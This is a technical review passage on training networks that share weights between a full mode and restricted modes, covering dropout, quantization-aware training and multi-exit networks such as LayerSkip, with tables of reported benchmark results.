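A smaller experiment gave partly different results. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024), in *STLM Engineering Report*, trained a model with about 50 million parameters on ample web text. Without dropout, its perplexity was 2.29. Lowering the dropout rate gradually from 0.1 to 0 over the first 5,000 steps gave 2.26, but switching it off abruptly at that point gave 2.33. Hillier and colleagues call the gain minor and haven't shown that it holds at other scales. They also found that dropout made gradients more variable, whereas the usual explanation for why early dropout should help is that it makes them less variable.

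### When the data repeat

If overfitting explains the difference between the early results and those for language models, dropout should help a language model again once it trains on the same data repeatedly. *To Repeat or Not To Repeat* (Xue, Fu and colleagues, 2023) tested this on T5, a model that fills in missing stretches of text. Hillier and colleagues tested it on their small model, with Simple English Wikipedia as the scarce data.

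| Model | Training data | Measure | No dropout | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Ample, no repetition | Accuracy (higher is better) | 64.5% | 63.6% |
| T5 | 134 million tokens, 256 epochs | Accuracy | 61.7% | 62.9% |
| 50-million-parameter model | Ample web text | Perplexity (lower is better) | 2.29 | 2.34 |
| 50-million-parameter model | Simple English Wikipedia, repeated | Perplexity | 2.26 | 1.88 |

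In both cases, dropout hurt when data were ample and helped when they were scarce. For the small model, converting perplexity to loss gives an increase of about 0.02 nats with ample data and a decrease of about 0.18 with scarce data. For T5, dropout recovered 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost to repetition, so it was a poor substitute for new text. Larger versions of T5 overfitted more, and the largest, with 2.8 billion parameters, did best with a dropout rate of 0.2 or 0.3.

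Simpler methods may provide part of the gain. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs. Dropout of 0.1 in the feed-forward layers raised average accuracy on six tasks from 46.83% to 51.30%. Stronger weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, reached 49.95% without removing any units. Dropout in the attention layers stopped the loss on new text from rising but barely improved the task scores. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) also finds that results on repeated data depend heavily on tuning the weight decay. A twin that seems to improve an overfitting model should therefore be compared with a baseline that has well-tuned weight decay.

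Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such a baseline in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Their method is also closer to a twin than dropout is, because it trains the unrestricted pass at every step. It adds 0.4 times the loss on a copy of the text with a random share of the tokens, up to half, hidden. It restricts the input rather than the network's units, but otherwise this is the joint loss of a twin used as a regularizer.

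With 100 million tokens of training text, repeated for 16 to 32 epochs, the second loss improved the ordinary pass at all five model sizes. The gain grew from about 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion, where the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. Larger models overfit more easily, so this too fits the explanation. But the baseline used only about half the computation. Xu and colleagues accept the extra computation because they expect training text to run out before computing power does. For a developer with plenty of fresh text, the benefit of the extra pass could be too small to justify the computation.

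Disturbing a network during training can help for reasons other than reducing overfitting, at least when a larger model supplies the targets. *Perturbing Inputs Improves Pretraining Distillation* (2026) adds noise to the input of a small model that learns to match a larger one's predictions. With well-tuned weight decay, the noise lowered the loss by about 0.020 nats, whether the training text was fresh or repeated for 16 epochs. For dropout in ordinary language-model training, the evidence still favours the simpler rule that it helps models that would otherwise overfit and hurts those that wouldn't.

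The timing of dropout also matters. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) suggested using no dropout in the first epoch and raising the rate as the data repeat. Xue and colleagues later found that T5 did about as well when dropout began after the first sixteenth of training as when it ran throughout. Removing a regularizer too soon can undo its effect. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) randomly varied how text splits into tokens, so that repeated passages looked different each time. In 16-epoch runs that stopped this halfway, the loss fell briefly from 1.232 to 1.225 bits per byte and then rose to 1.364. A twin that runs only early in training might similarly lose its influence on the weights.

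Yet *Dropout Universality* (2026) reports that early dropout lowered the test loss by 0.136 compared with a constant dropout rate, in a simple network trained for 50 epochs to classify spoken words. The best schedule evidently depends on the network and the task.

### What dropout does to features

Dropout could also make a network more readable. Srivastava and colleagues compared two small networks that compressed and reconstructed images of handwritten digits with similar error. Single units in the network trained without dropout didn't seem to detect anything meaningful, while many in the one trained with it responded to recognizable edges, strokes and spots. Dropout also lowered the average activation from 2.0 to about 0.7, and few units were highly active on any one image. In restricted Boltzmann machines, an older type of network, dropout also made activations sparser, but the features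 were coarser than the sharp strokes learned without it.

Later work on readability has focused on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of units. A unit then helps represent several features, which makes it polysemantic. Superposition works best when features are sparse (each is usually absent), because sparse features rarely interfere with one another.

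One researcher added dropout to toy models built to study this effect. Each model was trained to compress a list of features into a few hidden units and then reconstruct the list. With two units and five very sparse features, the model without dropout stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. The model with dropout never stored all five. At most, it stored features in opposite pairs aligned with individual units, which made them easier for a person to read. Models with 20 features and five units showed the same tendency.

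The likely reason is that random removal damages a feature more often when it is spread over more units. At a dropout rate of 0.4, a feature stored in one unit escapes damage 60% of the time, while one spread over three units escapes only about 22% of the time. However, when features were common and differed in importance, dropout led the model to store the less important ones weakly, which slightly increased superposition.

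At a rate of 0.4, these models were easier to read but reconstructed the features less well, and longer training didn't close the gap. A rate of 0.15 gave intermediate performance and superposition. Poor performance alone doesn't explain the drop in superposition, because an ordinary model whose training was stopped at the same level of performance still had much more.

This is consistent with the linear example in the previous section, where dropout favoured using two identical inputs over relying on one, because a network can be redundant without superposition. It can keep several clean copies of one feature, each in its own unit. When units are scarce, these copies take up room that other features could have used, which may be why the toy models stored fewer features. In a model with many layers, the copies could also be in different layers, where they would be harder to find.

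Liu and colleagues' editing experiments on language models provide some indirect evidence. With enough training, models without dropout were easier to edit using MEND, which converts the gradient for a desired correction into a targeted change to the weights. Dropout made little difference to editing with ReFT, which changes internal activations instead. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so that changing one leaves the others in place. They did not locate these copies, and ease of editing is at best a rough measure of how interpretable a model is. If they are right, dropout would make a common interpretability test less reliable. Researchers often switch off a unit to see whether the output depends on it, but if the model has another copy elsewhere, the output may barely change even if the model normally uses that unit.

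The toy models make it plausible that random removal can reduce superposition, but there is little reason to expect it to make a language model easy to follow. A layer with 8,192 units still has about 7,400 after dropout at a rate of 0.1, and the mask doesn't depend on which units matter for the input.

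## Experiments on number precision: quantization-aware training

Quantization stores a network's numbers with fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and often faster. A number with b bits can take only 2ᵇ values, so a 4-bit weight has 16 possible values and a 2-bit weight has four. Rounding a trained network usually works well at 8 bits but can make it perform much worse at 4 or fewer. Quantization-aware training therefore rounds during training as well. The rounding rule stays the same at every step, as a twin's restriction would, whereas a dropout mask changes.

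### Rounding one weight

Suppose a network has a single weight of 0.37 and the grid has a step of 0.25. The weight rounds to 0.25, so for an input of 2 the rounded pass predicts 0.5. If the target is 0.9 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.08. Its slope with respect to the rounded weight is 2 × (0.5 − 0.9) = −0.8, so increasing the weight would reduce the loss.

A small change to the stored weight usually doesn't change the rounded one. As the stored weight rises from 0.37, the rounded value stays at 0.25 until it jumps to 0.5 at 0.375. The exact gradient is zero on both sides of the jump, so gradient descent would never move the weight. The straight-through estimator treats rounding as the identity only when computing gradients, so it applies the slope of −0.8 directly to the stored weight. With a learning rate of 0.0025, three steps take the stored weight to 0.372, 0.374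 and 0.376. The first two leave the prediction unchanged. After the third, the rounded weight is 0.5, the prediction is 1.0 and the loss is 0.005. Training has to store the precise value so that these small updates can add up.

Bengio, Léonard and Courville named the estimator in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. They applied it to units that output either 0 or 1. The estimator is biased, meaning it differs from the true gradient even on average. It has the right sign with one layer of such units, but this isn't guaranteed with more layers.

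Their experiment is closer to an interpretable restriction than most later work on rounding. Binary gates switched on about a tenth of 2,000 hidden units in a network that classified handwritten digits. The straight-through estimator reached a test error of 1.39%, compared with 1.89% for an unbiased estimator. *MuProp* (2015) later did better on some tasks with a different unbiased method, so the bias can matter. (Some researchers use the same name for another estimator, which *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) derives from a model of random binary units.)

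In the one-weight example, the bias also affects the precise weight. A weight of 0.45 would predict 0.9 exactly, but training leaves the stored weight hovering around 0.375. While the weight rounds to 0.5, the prediction is too high, so training lowers the stored weight until it drops below 0.375, then pushes it back up. With rounding turned off, the network would predict about 0.75, with a loss of about 0.011, roughly twice the rounded pass's loss of 0.005 when its weight is 0.5. Training only a restricted mode can therefore leave the unrestricted mode worse than the restricted one, even when the unrestricted mode could have been perfect.

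Quant-Noise and multi-precision training both test mixing precisions. Quant-Noise rounds a random part of the weights at each step, while multi-precision training runs the same weights at several precisions and trains on all the losses. Ordinary quantization-aware training doesn't test mixing because it rounds every weight at every step.

### Quant-Noise

Fan, Stock and colleagues (2020), in *Training with Quantization Noise for Extreme Model Compression*, introduced Quant-Noise, which rounds a random subset of the weights at each training step to limit the bias of the straight-through estimator. The other weights get ordinary gradients, and because the selection is random, every weight regularly gets them. Rounding all the weights at every step would be ordinary quantization-aware training.

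They trained a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity after compression. The uncompressed model had a perplexity of 18.3. Besides rounding to 8 and 4 bits, they tried product quantization, which replaces small blocks of weights with the nearest entries in a codebook. Product quantization made the model 25 times smaller.

| Weights altered during training | 8 bits | 4 bits | Codebook |
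|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 39.4 | 25.2 |
| All | 21.0 | 34.1 | 41.2 |
| A random part | 18.7 | 21.8 | 20.7 |

At 4 bits, altering a random subset of the weights instead of all of them reduced the loss added by compression from 0.62 to 0.18 nats. With the codebook, altering all the weights did much worse than no preparation. Much of the 4-bit problem can also be removed by a better rounding rule that gives each channel of a layer its own scale. With this rule, a model with no preparation reached a perplexity of 21.2, and Quant-Noise improved this to 19.5.

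Fan and colleagues also measured perplexity in the unrestricted, full-precision mode. In the codebook experiments, it was 18.3 or 18.4 before compression, depending on the variant, so Quant-Noise did almost no harm to this mode. However, this was a mild test because the best setting altered only 5% of the weights at a time, so the network was always close to its standard mode.

Two further results are relevant to training a twin. Fan and colleagues replaced the codebook noise with a substitute that needs less computation, setting the selected blocks of weights to zero. The compressed model did just as well, with a perplexity of 21.0 compared with 21.1 for codebook noise. Evidently, a training restriction can help a mode that it only roughly resembles. They also trained a finished model for ten more epochs with the noise, which gave a perplexity of 20.9, almost as good as the 20.7 from using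 the noise throughout training. For a restriction this mild, including it from the start made little difference.

### Training several precisions together

In *AdaBits*, Jin, Yang and Liao (2019) first trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet at one precision after another. Training at 2 bits and then at 4 gave 76.3% accuracy at 4 bits, but accuracy at 2 bits fell to 29.5%, compared with 73.3% for a network trained only at 2 bits. Training at 4 bits and then at 2 did not hurt 2-bit accuracy but left 4-bit accuracy at 73.9%. They then trained all the precisions jointly, which largely avoided these losses.

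In *Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2019) ran the network at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 32 bits in each training step and added up the losses. This is the closest of these experiments to a twin because it included the full-precision (32-bit) mode.

In *Matryoshka Quantization*, Nair, Datta and colleagues (2025) extended joint training to language models with billions of weights. The lower-precision weights are nested in the highest-precision ones. An 8-bit weight is a whole number from 0 to 255, and its 2-bit version is the nearest of 0, 64, 128 and 192, so 53 becomes 64. They started from already trained models, rounded only the weights in the feed-forward layers, and trained on 100 million tokens. The language-model scores below are averages over six tasks. In each cell, the first number is the percentage accuracy of a standalone baseline at that precision, and the second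 is the shared network's.

| Network | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (Jin and colleagues) | – | – | 76.3 → 76.1 | 73.3 → 73.2 | – |
| ResNet-50 (Yu and colleagues) | 75.95 → 74.96 | 74.71 → 74.91 | 71.24 → 74.75 | 69.44 → 73.24 | 61.08 → 63.18 |
| Gemma-2 9B (Nair and colleagues) | – | 74.17 → 74.52 | 73.26 → 73.24 | 56.02 → 62.29 | – |
| Mistral 7B (Nair and colleagues) | – | 73.48 → 72.58 | 72.13 → 71.99 | 54.95 → 61.97 | – |

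The lowest precisions often appear to gain a lot from sharing weights, while the highest tends to lose up to about one point, but both effects are less clear than they look.

In the network that Yu and colleagues trained, only the full-precision mode lost accuracy, by 1.0 points. A smaller network, ResNet-18, lost 1.1 points at full precision. But the shared ImageNet networks trained for 80 epochs and the standalone ones for 120, so shorter training may explain part of the loss. Results on easier data were mixed. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision accuracy of three networks changed by −0.2 to +0.5 points. On photographs of house numbers, one small network got worse at every precision, losing 0.8 points at full precision and 2.7 at 1 bit.

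The gains at 2 and 4 bits partly reflect weak baselines. The standalone 4-bit ResNet-50 scored 71.2%, whereas Jin and colleagues reached 76.3% with the same architecture and a better training method. Yu and colleagues also used distillation, training each lower precision to match the outputs of the next higher one. Distillation explains only about 0.4 points of the 2-bit mode's 3.8-point gain, since that mode still scored 72.9% without it, although Yu and colleagues suggest it is the main reason for the gains.

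As a control for the language models, Nair and colleagues kept the nested 8-bit weights but trained only on the 2-bit loss. This gave 62.7% for Gemma-2 9B and 61.5% for Mistral 7B, very close to the 62.3% and 62.0% from joint training. Nearly all the gain therefore came from how the method represents 2-bit weights rather than from training the other precisions alongside them. The researchers suggest that the six extra bits allow more freedom in setting the first two during training.

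At very low precision, accuracy is sensitive to details such as how many values a weight can take. A bug in the experiments for the paper's first draft allowed five values at 2 bits instead of four. Few weights used the fifth value, but when Nair and colleagues later tested it deliberately, it raised the accuracy of Gemma-2 9B by about five points.

Sharing one set of weights raised Mistral 7B's loss by 0.020 nats at 8 bits and 0.043 at 4 bits, and lowered it by 0.175 at 2 bits. Training weighted the 8-bit and 4-bit losses at 0.2 each and the 2-bit loss at 1, so the 2-bit mode had most of the influence. The higher precisions still stayed close to their baselines, which suggests that the models had room to accommodate the 2-bit mode.

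Three later results fit this pattern:

- *Bit-by-Bit* (2026) used one training run on Mistral 7B for three precisions and reached average scores of 73.5% at 8 bits, 73.2% at 4 and 65.4% at 2.
- *WinQ* (2026) trained a Llama model with a billion weights jointly at 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, using no more computation than a single-precision run. Perplexity rose by 1.7 and accuracy fell by 1.6% compared with single-precision models. Sharing looks more expensive in this comparison because each precision gets only part of the training.
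- *MatGPTQ* (2026) obtains nested precisions without full training, by adjusting a finished model on a small set of texts. In tests reported by *Any-Rate* (2026), a version that covered 2, 3 and 4 bits kept 93% of the original accuracy at 4 bits. A version for 3, 4 and 8 bits did better at 4 but had no usable 2-bit mode.

The image classifiers needed some private parameters for each precision. Low precision changes the spread of a layer's activations, and when Yu and colleagues made all precisions share their normalization statistics, training failed to converge. Separate statistics added only 0.4 megabytes per precision to a 102-megabyte model. Jin and colleagues also gave each precision its own clipping level, the value at which a layer cuts off large activations before rounding them. In MobileNet V1, a small classifier, this raised 4-bit accuracy from 70.8% to 71.1%, compared with 71.3%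 for a standalone network.

The gradients at different precisions also agreed unusually well. Yu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of about 0.91 between the 1-bit and 32-bit gradients, and higher values between neighbouring precisions. Gradients from two passes that use very different sets of units might agree much less.

A shared network also needs training under the most severe restriction it will run under. A classifier that Yu and colleagues trained at 1 and 8 bits scored 89.6% on CIFAR-10 at 2 bits. One trained at 2 and 8 bits scored 10% at 1 bit, no better than chance. If an operator wants to vary the number of active units in a twin, it would be sensible to include the smallest number in training.

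### Full precision after training only with rounding

The evidence is less reassuring when training includes no loss on the standard mode. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, write that turning off rounding in a model trained with 4-bit weights and activations doesn't restore the performance of an ordinary model and may even lower accuracy further. They attribute this to the weights having adapted to the rounding errors, as in the one-weight example. They don't report how large the difference is.

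When Jin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 only at 2 bits and ran it at 4, its accuracy was 41.1%. Recomputing the normalization statistics raised this to 73.4%, which is 2.9 points below a network trained at 4 bits and almost the same as the 73.3% it reached at 2 bits. The extra precision barely helped because training had never used it. In the control by Nair and colleagues, training only on the 2-bit loss reduced accuracy at 4 and 8 bits by about two points.

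None of these networks ran at full precision, and no one seems to have published the unrounded loss of a large language model trained entirely with rounding. The results still support the earlier conclusion that a twin's standard mode needs its own loss.

### How the error changes with size, data and bits

Chen and colleagues trained 268 models with rounding and compared their losses with those of ordinary models of the same size. This measures the effect of the restriction itself, separately from any effect of sharing weights. The models had between 74 and 595 million weights and saw between 10 and 100 billion tokens. For 4-bit weights and activations, the added loss in nats closely follows

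δ = 0.158 · D^0.0745 · (log₂ G)^0.778 / N^0.219

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and G is how many numbers share one rounding scale. With 595 million weights, 100 billion tokens and groups of 128, this gives about 0.057 nats, or 6% higher perplexity. The formula also predicted the losses of models with 973 million weights trained on up to 200 billion tokens.

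Doubling the model size N reduces the quantization error by about 14%, while training on ten times as many tokens increases it by about 19%. If model and data both grow tenfold, the error falls by about 28%. Small experiments on a twin could therefore overstate the harm from a restriction because the model is small, or understate it because the training run is short. Whether the harm from removing activations follows similar trends is an open question.

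For a model with 595 million weights, the fitted formulas give an error of about 0.021 nats when only the weights are rounded to 4 bits, and 0.040 when only the activations are. The weight error also shrinks faster as models grow. Averaged over the experiments, it roughly halved between 74 and 594 million weights, while the activation error fell by about a third. These results are somewhat discouraging for a twin that restricts activations.

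The shape of the network may matter as well as its size. Fan and colleagues found that narrowing their transformer's feed-forward layers widened the gap between the compressed and uncompressed modes, but removing layers did not. They attribute this to narrower layers having less redundancy in their weights, which fits the earlier argument that spare capacity makes sharing weights easier.

A simple calculation helps explain why the damage grows so quickly as the number of bits falls. If rounding errors are small, independent and average zero, the loss they add near a minimum is proportional to the square of the grid step. Four bits divide a range of values into 15 steps and 2 bits divide it into 3, so the step is five times as large at 2 bits and the added loss should be 25 times as large. Nair and colleagues report baselines that can be used to check this, made with OmniQuant, a method that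 leaves the weights alone and tunes only how they are scaled, shifted and rounded. Between 4 and 2 bits, the added loss grew by a factor of about 27 in Gemma-2 2B, 26 in Gemma-2 9B and 70 in Mistral 7B. The close match for the Gemma models may be partly luck, because the approximation assumes small changes but the loss of Gemma-2 9B rose by 0.87 nats.

Quantization-aware training reduces this damage. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) divided a fixed number of tokens between ordinary training and a final stage with rounding. The rounded models came close to full-precision performance at 4 and 6 bits, but the gap was larger at 1 and 2 bits. A final stage that is too short leaves the weights poorly adapted to rounding, and one that is too long also hurts performance because it uses biased gradients for steps that could have used exact ones. A developer who adds a restricted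 pass late in training would similarly have to choose how much of the training to give it.

### How closely rounding resembles an interpretable restriction

In the original eight-unit layer, the activations range from 0 to 3. With 4 bits, the grid step is 0.2, so rounding changes each activation by at most 0.1. The rounded pass is a slightly noisy copy of the full one, and a person would find it just as hard to follow. With 1 bit, each activation becomes 0 or 3. Units 1 and 4 become 3 and the rest become 0, so the rounded pass uses the same two units as the pass that keeps the two largest activations. The 1-bit pass scores 2.7, compared with 2.3 for the pass that keeps the two largest activations and 2.1 for the full pass.

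Very low precision is therefore the better guide to how a twin might perform, and results there are worse than at 8 or 4 bits. Even the best of the 2-bit language models above, Gemma-2 9B, fell from 74.4% to about 62%. The drop was about the same with or without the other precisions in training, so most of it came from the 2-bit restriction rather than from sharing weights. Similarly, a twin that removes most activations could have a standard mode that does well and a restricted mode that performs too poorly to use. Giving the restricted mode more weight in the joint loss would not help much if it already performs about as well as its standalone baseline.

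The resemblance is limited even at 1 bit. Each 1-bit weight in Yu and colleagues' network keeps its sign, so every connection remains and each unit still depends on all the units before it. Rounding errors also partly cancel because some are positive and some negative, whereas a pass that removes activations after a ReLU can only lower their values.

A layer that is hard to round to 4 bits may be comparatively easy to make sparse. Chen and colleagues traced much of the 4-bit error to a few very large activations inside the feed-forward layers, which 4 bits can't represent well alongside the many small ones. A pass that keeps only the largest activations preserves these large values and drops the small ones.

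## Experiments on depth: networks with several exits

A multi-exit network can stop early because it has output layers, called heads, at one or more intermediate depths as well as at the end. The run through every layer corresponds to a twin's standard mode, and the shorter runs are restricted modes. Training usually minimizes a weighted sum of the losses at all the exits:

L(θ) = Σₖ wₖ·Lₖ(θ)

Here Lₖ is the loss at exit k and wₖ is its weight. With two exits whose weights add up to one, this is the joint loss of a twin.

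A common rule is to stop a run at the first exit whose top answer has a probability above a threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and the first exit gives its top answer a probability of 0.6, the run continues. If the second exit then gives 0.85, the run stops there and skips the later layers. Engineers choose the thresholds on held-out data so that the average run fits a computing budget.

The exits share only some of their weights. In a 12-layer network with an extra exit after layer 4, that exit's loss updates only the first four layers and its own head, while the last eight layers get gradients only from the final loss. An interpretable mode that keeps only the K largest activations would share nearly all its weights with the standard mode, so the two modes may interfere more than the exits of a multi-exit network do.

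### Heads that only help training

Researchers first added intermediate heads to make deep networks easier to train. The gradient from the output can become too weak to train the first layers as it travels back through the network. A head near the input gives those layers a more direct signal. *Training Deeper Convolutional Networks with Deep Supervision* (2015) describes two early designs. Deeply supervised networks had a classifier on every hidden layer and added each classifier's loss to the final loss, while the image classifier GoogLeNet had auxiliary classifiers at only a few layers. These heads served as regularizers, meant to improve the final output.

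*BranchyNet* (2017) kept the heads after training so that easy inputs could exit early. It still presents them as good for the full network, claiming that they regularize the main path and help its lower layers learn useful features. But according to *Dynamic Hierarchical Mimicking Towards Consistent Optimization Objectives* (2020), attaching simple classifiers to the hidden layers of very deep image networks can make the networks perform worse.

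### How an early exit harms the last one

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, added a single intermediate classifier to a residual network, trying six positions, and gave the two losses equal weight. On CIFAR-100, the extra classifier reduced the final accuracy by up to 7% relative to the same network without it, and the reduction was greater when the classifier was closer to the input.

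They hypothesize that this happens because the early classifier pushes the layers below it to form features that predict the label immediately. Those layers would then discard information that later layers could have used to make a better prediction.

For example, suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features, a and b, is present. A third feature, c, matches the label 95% of the time, with random errors. An early layer can pass on only two of the three features, and the early head is linear. A linear head can't learn anything useful from a and b, so its loss on them is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the later layers can combine them and predict the label perfectly. If the early layer passes on a and b, the two heads' losses add up to 0.69. If it passes on c and one of the others, each head has a loss of about 0.20, for a total of 0.40. Joint training with equal weights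 therefore favours c, and the final accuracy falls from 100% to 95%. A layer with room for all three features would avoid the conflict.

Huang and colleagues found that a densely connected network, in which every layer receives the outputs of all previous layers, suffered much less from early exits. If one layer discards information, later layers can still get it from the layers before. Their design, MSDNet, combines these connections with the coarse, whole-image features that early classifiers need, computing them from the first layer on. On ImageNet it reached about 75% accuracy, roughly 6 points more than a residual network with the same average computation.

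A similar bypass could protect a twin's standard mode, but only by giving that mode information the restricted pass doesn't use. The restricted pass would then be a poorer guide to the standard mode.

### Rescaling gradients and weighting exits

Other remedies change the training but not the architecture. *Improved Techniques for Training Adaptive Deep Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) addresses the training instability that comes from summing the gradients of several exits. In a network with five exits, the first block of layers gets the sum of five gradients and the last block gets only one, so the updates to the early layers vary more. The paper's method, gradient equilibrium, gives each block the average of the gradients from the exits above it instead of the sum, and doesn't change the forward pass.

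On ImageNet, this raised the accuracy of a five-exit MSDNet at every exit, from 56.6% to 57.1% at the first and from 71.3% to 72.1% at the last. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at the last exit rose by only 0.1 points. The method corrects the size of the gradients but not their direction, so it can't remove a conflict like the one between c and the other two features.

Li and colleagues also tried distillation, training the earlier exits to match the last one's predictions. This improved the first ImageNet exit by 0.5 points and left the last almost unchanged. Passing each exit's prediction forward as a starting point for the next one raised the last exit from 71.8% to 73.3% on CIFAR-100, but by only 0.3 points on ImageNet.

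A developer can also give deeper exits larger weights. *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?* (Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a 50-layer residual network and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Weights that increased with depth raised accuracy by 1.1 points with the full computing budget and lowered it by 1.7 points with a quarter of that budget. Changing the weights mostly moves performance from one mode to another, as changing λ does in a twin.

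### Training in stages

Kubaty and colleagues compared three training schedules in more detail. Disjoint training trains an ordinary network, then freezes it and trains only the added exit heads, so they can't affect the shared layers. Joint training includes all the exits from the start. Mixed training trains an ordinary network first, then trains the network and exits together. Each cell in the table gives the percentage accuracy with a quarter of the full computation, then with all of it. ViT-T and ViT-S are small transformers for images.

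| Network and data | Disjoint | Joint | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 52.6 / 73.8 | 62.8 / 74.2 | 62.2 / 75.9 |
| ViT-T, CIFAR-100 | 28.3 / 64.0 | 40.9 / 66.5 | 41.7 / 70.3 |
| ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 38.5 / 65.7 | 53.0 / 65.0 | 52.9 / 67.2 |
| ViT-T, ImageNet | 10.2 / 71.6 | 36.4 / 68.4 | 35.9 / 71.2 |
| ViT-S, ImageNet | 10.2 / 78.4 | 50.1 / 76.4 | 49.5 / 78.3 |

Disjoint training doesn't change the shared layers to suit the early exits. This keeps the standard mode's full-budget score close to that of an ordinary network but leaves the early exits very weak. Larger heads, which add private parameters, don't make up for this. With ViT-T on TinyImageNet, they raised quarter-budget accuracy from 26.4% to 34.0%, while joint training reached 42.5% with the smallest heads. For a restricted mode to perform well, the shared layers have to change too.

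Compared with disjoint training, joint training helped the full network on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images, but hurt it on the much larger ImageNet. Dropout and skipped layers showed a similar pattern, which suggests that extra exits also help mainly by reducing overfitting. Results on the small data sets may therefore make joint training look better than it would be for language models.

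On ImageNet, mixed training removed most of the harm, leaving the full network 0.4 points below the disjoint one for ViT-T and 0.1 points below for ViT-S. It worked less well when Kubaty and colleagues adapted a larger image transformer, already trained on ImageNet, to CIFAR-100. There, mixed training scored 88.2% at full budget, against 90.0% for disjoint training.

Starting with ordinary training worked better for these image networks, unlike in the earlier one-weight example, where adding the twin to a finished network could leave training stuck at a poor compromise. Kubaty and colleagues also examined the weights of a small residual network trained on CIFAR-10. After they matched corresponding units, the loss stayed low along the whole path from the disjoint solution to the mixed one, whereas the joint solution lay in a different low-loss region. Mixed training seems to have accommodated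 the exits without moving far from the ordinary network. At full budget, rescaling the gradients did not improve mixed training.

### LayerSkip

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) trained language models that can stop after any layer. Earlier methods often gave each exit its own output head, but LayerSkip uses the model's ordinary head for all of them, so no exit has parameters of its own. The main purpose is speed. Early layers draft text, and the full model then checks it.

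The method combines two changes to training. One is random layer skipping, here called layer dropout, with higher rates for later layers. Counting layers from 0 to L − 1, the skipping rate for layer l is

p_max·(2^(l/(L − 1)) − 1)

With 32 layers and a maximum rate of 0.1, the rate is zero for the first layer, about 4% for the sixteenth and 10% for the last. When training starts from scratch, the rates also rise from zero over the run.

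The other change is an exit loss, with weights that grow roughly as the square of the depth. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the last layer has about five times the weight of layer 16. Scoring every layer at every step slowed training and reduced the last layer's accuracy, so Elhoushi and colleagues rotated through the layers. For this model, they included each layer's exit loss in one step out of eight.

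LayerSkip continued training two Llama 2 models on 52 billion tokens and later applied the method to Llama 3 models, using 419 billion tokens for the 8-billion-parameter model. The table compares the last layer with the layer halfway through. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and TriviaQA asks open-ended questions. In each cell, the first number is for the baseline and the second is for LayerSkip.

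| Model | Wikipedia perplexity, last | Wikipedia perplexity, middle | MMLU, last | MMLU, middle | TriviaQA, last | TriviaQA, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.32 → 4.30 | 1,900 → 8.12 | 46.0 → 43.1 | 38.9 → 40.2 | 58.5 → 56.8 | 0.6 → 11.8 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.97 → 3.98 | 507 → 10.5 | 55.2 → 53.7 | 49.2 → 52.9 | 66.2 → 66.3 | 4.4 → 11.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.63 → 5.38 | 110,000 → 12.2 | 66.5 → 60.5 | 27.6 → 38.1 | 65.5 → 62.5 | 0 → 14.8 |
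| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.52 → 8.38 | 218,000 → 22.1 | 31.2 → 24.8 | 25.8 → 25.9 | 36.1 → 31.3 | 0 → 2.0 |

The middle layers improved greatly but remained much weaker than the last layer. In Llama 2 7B, stopping halfway through the network still added about 0.64 nats to the loss. The last layer's perplexity barely worsened, but its scores on question-answering benchmarks often fell, by as much as six points on MMLU.

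The exit loss may not be the only cause of these drops. The Llama 2 baselines are the original models without the additional training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the exit loss from the effects of the new text and the layer dropout. In Llama 3 8B, the last layer predicted Wikipedia text better after LayerSkip training but did worse on MMLU, which suggests that the choice of text also mattered.

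The experiments on training from scratch have a more suitable baseline. Elhoushi and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 26 billion tokens, with and without LayerSkip. At the last layer, LayerSkip did slightly worse on some tasks and better on others. But the LayerSkip models used learning rates at least twice as high, because layer dropout needed higher rates to maintain accuracy. Some tasks were also too hard for any of the models after so few tokens, so the near-chance scores on those tasks can't show whether LayerSkip reduced ability.

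A stronger exit loss can reduce the last layer's accuracy more. Elhoushi and colleagues set the exit loss to full strength when they fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn requests into structured commands. Exact matches rose from 0 to about 77% at layer 12 but fell by 3 percentage points at the last layer.

### Why newer models may be harder to convert

Elhoushi and colleagues think Llama 3 lost more accuracy because its middle layers started further from producing usable predictions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on three amounts of text. With more text, the last layer's perplexity fell, but the middle layer's rose sharply unless training included the exit loss. Layer dropout by itself reduced the rise. Long ordinary training may therefore make a network harder to convert, which is a reason to include exits from the start.

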